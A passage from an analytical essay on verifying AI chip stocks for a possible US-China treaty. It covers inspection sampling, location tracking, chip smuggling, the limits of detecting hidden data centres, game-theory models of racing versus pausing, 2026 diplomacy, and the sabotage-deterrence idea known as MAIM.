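If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or a million. Inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves and prevent the owner from moving chips between sites during the count. However, sampling can only reveal that declared chips are missing, and even checking every entry in the register would not reveal undeclared chips.

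Scher and Thiergart's main concern about chips reporting their own location is that a government could extract a chip's secret key and make another device respond in the chip's place. They think existing chips are probably not secure enough to withstand the most capable states. Engineers could instead enclose each chip and a small second processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They could add this to chips already in use, but inspectors would have to find those chips first.

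| Method | Estimated readiness, from November 2024 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and locations | Under a year | Owners can leave chips out |
| Site inspections and cameras | Possible immediately | The host country has to admit inspectors |
| Secure location reports from new chips | At least two years | A stolen key lets another device answer |
| Tamper-proof cases for existing chips | One to two years to develop, about one more to make and fit | Inspectors need access to each chip |

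The estimated two-year minimum for developing secure location reports has now passed, but that estimate assumed a serious development effort with extensive testing. After that effort, new chips would need more than a year to make up most of the world's stock.

To find undeclared chips, governments would need satellites, electricity records, informers and spies. The estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* show that smaller sites leave much less physical evidence. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

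Electricity records have the same limitation, and the local utility has to provide them. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but cryptocurrency miners, smelters and paper mills also use a lot of power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 domestic cryptocurrency mining sites, some far larger than 10 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a hundred AI chips.

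These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a search for data centres might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 chips. The 10,000 figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

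The costs of enforcement are less clear than the technical limits. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves the question of how to reduce these costs for later research, but predicts that they will rise as the threshold falls, because more people will have enough chips to break the rules.

### Smuggling and location checks in December 2026

Export controls already provide a partial test of chip tracking, and the results so far are poor. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang blamed a supply chain in which chips pass through several companies before they reach a data centre.

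The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) shows how a simple count can fail. Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, where the computers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before installation. Chips cannot report their location while boxed, so someone has to open the boxes to check. Huang testified that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, and then stopped selling to the company. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

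The number of smuggled chips may be large. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that US prosecutors charged three people in March with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s. The real number is uncertain because the charge also covers other technology and prices differ between chips.

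Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delays and server data to check whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, or around 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and cites a CSET estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

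A location error of 20 miles is usually small enough to show that a chip has been moved to China, although it could not reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. It is much too large for enforcing the MIRI draft's rule on unmonitored clusters, because an inspector would need to know whether 17 chips were in the same building or in 17 different ones.

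Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott cleared the act and two other chip bills on 3 December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed, and they expected to release the text within days. The defence bill had not yet passed, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

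In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Yet Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Both statements could be true if Nvidia can build a location check that works against ordinary smugglers but not against a determined government.

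The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company that knew when the auditors were coming could move chips beforehand. Her objection would matter more for a cap between rival states, since a government could use its own trucks and soldiers to move the chips.

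Even if the act works as its supporters intend, it would count only chips that go abroad, not the enormous stock inside the United States or the chips China makes for itself. One of the other two bills would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a recent and powerful generation, for at least 18 months. If China then buys more from its own manufacturers, American records will become a worse guide to China's total. The Chinese government has objected to the three bills, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, so it is unlikely to see American tracking as a neutral basis for an agreement.

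### What a hidden 1% could do

An accurate count can still miss enough chips for a country to break a treaty. Suppose a country owns a million H100-equivalents and inspectors find 99% of them. At 50% utilisation, as before, the remaining 10,000 could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 days, provided the country can use them together efficiently. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 230 days.

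The hidden chips would use about 10 megawatts, so a single site would be near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The country could split them among ten sites and accept slower training. At the price used above, 10,000 H100s cost a little over $300 million, less than the billions that Scher and Thiergart assume a state might spend on evading an agreement.

How accurate the count needs to be depends on the limit it is meant to enforce. Suppose negotiators want any secret training run at the limit to take at least a year, so that informers and spies have time to discover it. The largest hidden stock they could tolerate would be:

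| Limit on training | Hidden H100s that would need a year | Share of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 63 | 0.006% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 630 | 0.06% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,300 | 0.6% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 63,000 | 6% |

No plausible inspection could account for all but 63 chips in a million, so a low limit on training can't depend on the count alone. The MIRI draft adds restrictions on research and protection for informers. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could still be enforced if inspectors missed 6% of the chips. That standard is much more realistic, although Epoch AI could not trace 22% of the world's frontier chips to a particular company. Aguirre's limit also allows far more capable models, so negotiators would accept more danger from lawful training in return for rules they could enforce.

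### What a correct count leaves open

If inspectors knew about every chip, a rival could rule out a quick large run by a country with a low total. A country with only 10,000 H100-equivalents, for example, would need more than six years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A high total shows only that a large run is possible, not what the chips are doing. Both the United States and China already have high totals.

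The location of a chip also doesn't show who uses it. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries over the internet, a practice that one of the bills before Congress would restrict. If a Chinese company rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia from an American firm, negotiators have to decide which country's ceiling the chips count towards. A stock cap based on location alone would encourage companies to use chips in countries that are still below their ceilings.

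A chip count would leave out some computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips, but notes that better methods for training over slow connections could make gaming chips useful too. Even a perfect count would miss the theft of a finished model, which needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train.

Scher and Thiergart suggest also accounting for chip-hours, to find out what the counted chips are doing. The operator of a data centre records how it used its chips, and inspectors check enough of the records to show that too few hours remain for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 50% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, so inspectors could rule it out by confirming that a little under a quarter of the month's total went to other work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only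 about 560,000, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the total to rule it out.

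## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept either plan

Inspectors can account for chip-hours only if both governments let them in, and each will want to know how much it would give up compared with its rival. That depends on how many chips each country has and how fast it is getting more.

### Who has the chips

About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data and puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents. These figures imply about 14.4 million in the United States and 2 million in China.

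The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. To declare its true stock at the start of an agreement, China would have to admit to holding these chips, so negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty.

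The US share of AI computing power is growing. The United States acquired 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models. Its own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

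The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Sales growth has slowed a little. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

The table compares three possible deals with a year of no agreement. The no-agreement figures are based on the assumption that the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold that year, with 78% of the new chips going to the United States and 10% to China. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

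| Outcome | United States | China | US lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year without an agreement | 37.8 | 5.0 | 32.8 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Freeze at today's stocks | 14.4 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings of 5 million | 5.0 | Up to 5.0 | None, once China reaches the ceiling | 1 to 1 |
| Both countries cut by half | 7.2 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 to 1 |

Under a freeze, the United States would forgo 23.4 million new chips and China only 3 million, but China would stay far behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Chinese leaders would see this as a trap if they trusted Huawei to catch up, but if they believed Epoch AI's forecast, they might see the frozen ratio as the best they were likely to get.

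Equal ceilings would suit China much better. The United States would have to give up about 65% of its chips, while China could keep adding chips for a year at its expected pace. Congress seems very unlikely to accept that. Even Anthropic, whose leaders want to slow AI development, argues that the United States and its allies should protect their lead over China.

Proportional cuts would preserve the American advantage but take away chips that both countries have already paid for, and the gain in safety would be small. At 50% utilisation, a million H100s could still complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's limit, in about 23 days. To make that run take a year, each country would have to cut its stock to about 63,000 chips, a reduction of 97% for China and 99.6% for the United States.

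This helps explain why the most detailed proposals limit training rather than national stocks. A training limit is the same for both countries, so nobody has to negotiate a ratio. The United States would still have about seven times as many chips as China for running the models the agreement allowed. It would also bear more of the financial loss, since five American companies own an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

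Rented chips could undermine any of these bargains. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes them because it counts only hardware that has physically entered China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. The range is wide because the providers do not publish the figure. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would have access to more than half the world's computing power, and American negotiators would see a freeze based on location very differently.

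### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium usually argue that each country would do better to keep racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theory model to show that whether this is true depends on how bad each government thinks losing control of superintelligence would be.

The model has two players, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a player faster, but if a player that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both countries, compared with none if the winner paused. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.

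If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Each player then has two thresholds. Writing s for the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), B for (1 − s) ÷ σ, and L for the player's chance of losing when both make the same choice, a player prefers to pause

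- if its rival pauses, when C > W × (1 − e^(−B)) × L ÷ (1 − s) − 1
- if its rival races, when C > s × W × (e^B − 1) × L ÷ (1 − s) − 1

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Low C | Middling C | High C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6, both race | From 1.6 to 8.9, both race or both pause | Above 8.9, both pause |
| 88% | Below 1.4, both race | From 1.4 to 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | Above 3.6, both pause |

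When the two are level, there is a wide middle range in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, and it is where inspections would be most useful. When one has a clear lead, trust is no longer the problem. The Frontrunner is confident enough to pause by itself, but the Laggard sees a chance to overtake. The model therefore implies that if the United States is well ahead, it is China that needs persuading.

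Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ has a similar effect, because a country that is unsure whether a sprint would succeed has less reason to risk one.

In David Tan's model, fear of catastrophe does not slow the race because one player is assumed to deploy an unsafe system if the other waits. Here, a country that pauses may still win and so prevent the catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe affects whether a country pauses.

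Under the model's "moratorium", though, one player still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize, whereas a real moratorium might leave both countries without superintelligence for decades. If that outcome were worth nothing to either country, and a country that broke the moratorium was sure to win, breaking it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A country would then comply only if C were above about 5.7, so the threshold of 1.6 is probably much too low for the kind of halt that MIRI wants.

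The 15% risk is also a judgement drawn from surveys of researchers. With a 5% risk, closer to the usual median forecast for human extinction, the lower threshold at parity rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. Their model has only two players, each moves only once, and a loser cannot go on to build its own system. Each government is a single decision-maker that faces no elections. The model also leaves out sabotage and inspection, so it cannot show which would do more to keep a pause stable.

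The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising. It cites open letters, the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. Aguirre co-wrote the paper, and his Future of Life Institute organised some of the letters and polling. This is decent evidence about public opinion, but the model depends on what the people who would sign an agreement believe.

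### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In July, sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks with China planned for September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected the two sides to try to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model". A cap on training would also need such definitions.

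*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first dialogue took place shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to discuss SI incidents. The deadline for the next meeting is November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

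The American name for the arrangements is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one describes the same arrangements as an AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The American wording is therefore not evidence of an agreement about superintelligence in the sense that Hendrycks and colleagues use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

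Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US government later said the leaders had also agreed that people should take part in major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

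None of these reported commitments limits chip stocks or training runs, or restricts the sabotage of AI projects. The incident channel comes closest, because a government that found an intruder in its data centres could use it to ask whether the other government had ordered the attack.

For now, chips remain a matter of trade policy and export controls. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more capable version of the H100. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision, arguing that AI progress had levelled off, a judgement that now looks wrong. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions again. Beijing would have good reason to ask whether an American promise about chips would last for decades when the policy had changed direction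 within a year.

### What experts and AI companies have proposed

Some experts have gone further than their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened a US-China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes recommendations that two participants published in September. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

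The reported proposals do not cover chip stocks, but they would affect sabotage. Sisson's rule would still let a president order a cyberattack on a data centre, because a person would be making the decision. Jiang's protection for energy systems could rule out attacks on a data centre's power supply, depending on which systems the governments agreed to protect. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

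A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. An escalation ladder that leaves time to negotiate between rungs would have to allow for that delay.

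Leaders of American AI companies have also called for tighter rules. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei argued in an essay that the leading developers must pace their work, and that this would require the United States and China to cooperate. He also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

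Both governments at first saw the same proposal as a trick to benefit the other. Trump called the fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. ChinaTechNews reports that the rhetoric has since cooled, but to agree on a treaty the two governments would still have to overcome that suspicion as well as disagreements over numbers.

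### Threat first or agreement first

Neither government has a strong reason to accept inspections today, so supporters of both plans need a way to pressure both governments. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the threat of sabotage. The MIRI draft starts from agreed rules and allows disrupting forbidden projects only as a last resort.

| | Threat first | Agreement first |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent it needs | Nobody's | Both governments' |
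| What each side must know at the start | Where the rival's leading project is and how dangerous it has become | Which sites and chips the other side declares |
| What triggers a response | A line that each state draws for itself | A breach of a written rule |
| How it might fail early | The rival hides its work or threatens retaliation | The talks never produce a treaty |

The great advantage of starting with a threat is that the United States or China could do it alone and at once, by announcing which projects it would sabotage. The threatening state would then have to get its rival to cooperate, and a rival leader who admitted inspectors under threat would look weak at home. Other countries might also side with the target, especially if they doubted that its project was dangerous.

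An agreement makes enforcement easier to justify, since inspectors from both countries could confirm a breach of a rule that both had accepted. Allies and trading partners could then join in sanctions before anyone considered sabotage. But an agreement needs extensive cooperation at the start, when the two countries trust each other least. The MIRI draft would also let the United States and China each veto action against themselves. If one broke the rules, the other would have to decide for itself how to respond, much as it would under MAIM.

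How much an agreement relies on sabotage depends partly on how many chips it leaves in place. Under a freeze, a country could expel the inspectors and use a tenth of its chips for one training run. At 50% utilisation, the United States would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 days and China in about 116. Sanctions rarely work in 16 days, so China would need a way to disable the American chips quickly or would have no remedy. If each country held only 63,000 chips, the same run would take a year, leaving time for sanctions to work. Deep cuts would therefore reduce the need for threats of sabotage, but they are also the hardest to negotiate.

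The two orders could also overlap. The governments might first exchange lists of their largest data centres, then allow a few reciprocal visits and agree that expelling inspectors would be a serious breach. Each could quietly prepare its response without publicly threatening projects that broke no rule. September's dialogue would be a good place to propose the exchange. Both sides would give up some secrecy by sharing the lists, but much less than under the full MIRI draft, since satellites can already find most of the large sites.

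### Has MAIM become the default?

If MAIM is the default, as its authors maintain, governments should sabotage threatening AI projects or hold back for fear of sabotage. The first is hard to test, because covert sabotage may never come to light. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that a campaign of sabotage was under way, and a 20% chance that such a campaign would become public within two years, should still think after two quiet years that its probability was

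(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26%

Restraint is much easier to observe, and there is little sign of it. American companies have kept adding chips very quickly, and Trump has promised not to let regulation suppress AI. A government that expected sabotage would be more likely to offer inspections or warn its companies against automated AI research.

China's behaviour also fits poorly with MAIM. If the theory's first step is right, Beijing should be alarmed that its main rival is taking 78% of the world's new AI computing power. But in public it has asked for more dialogue and agreed to extend a trade truce. Chinese leaders may doubt that superintelligence is close, as Mazarr's account of their thinking suggests, or they may fear American retaliation. They may also be preparing attacks in secret.

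The United States does try to slow China's AI projects, but its main visible tool has been refusing to sell China chips. This is cheaper and safer than sabotage, and it works even if Washington is unsure what Chinese laboratories are doing. The MAIM paper proposes export controls mainly against terrorists and small hostile states, but Washington uses them against its largest rival. China cannot withhold chips from the United States in the same way, although its control of rare earths gives it some leverage.

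Since 2025, nobody has visibly made the threat that MAIM depends on, and it has not visibly restrained anyone. This counts against describing MAIM as a form of deterrence that states already live under. It does not refute Hendrycks's forecast, which concerns a later stage.
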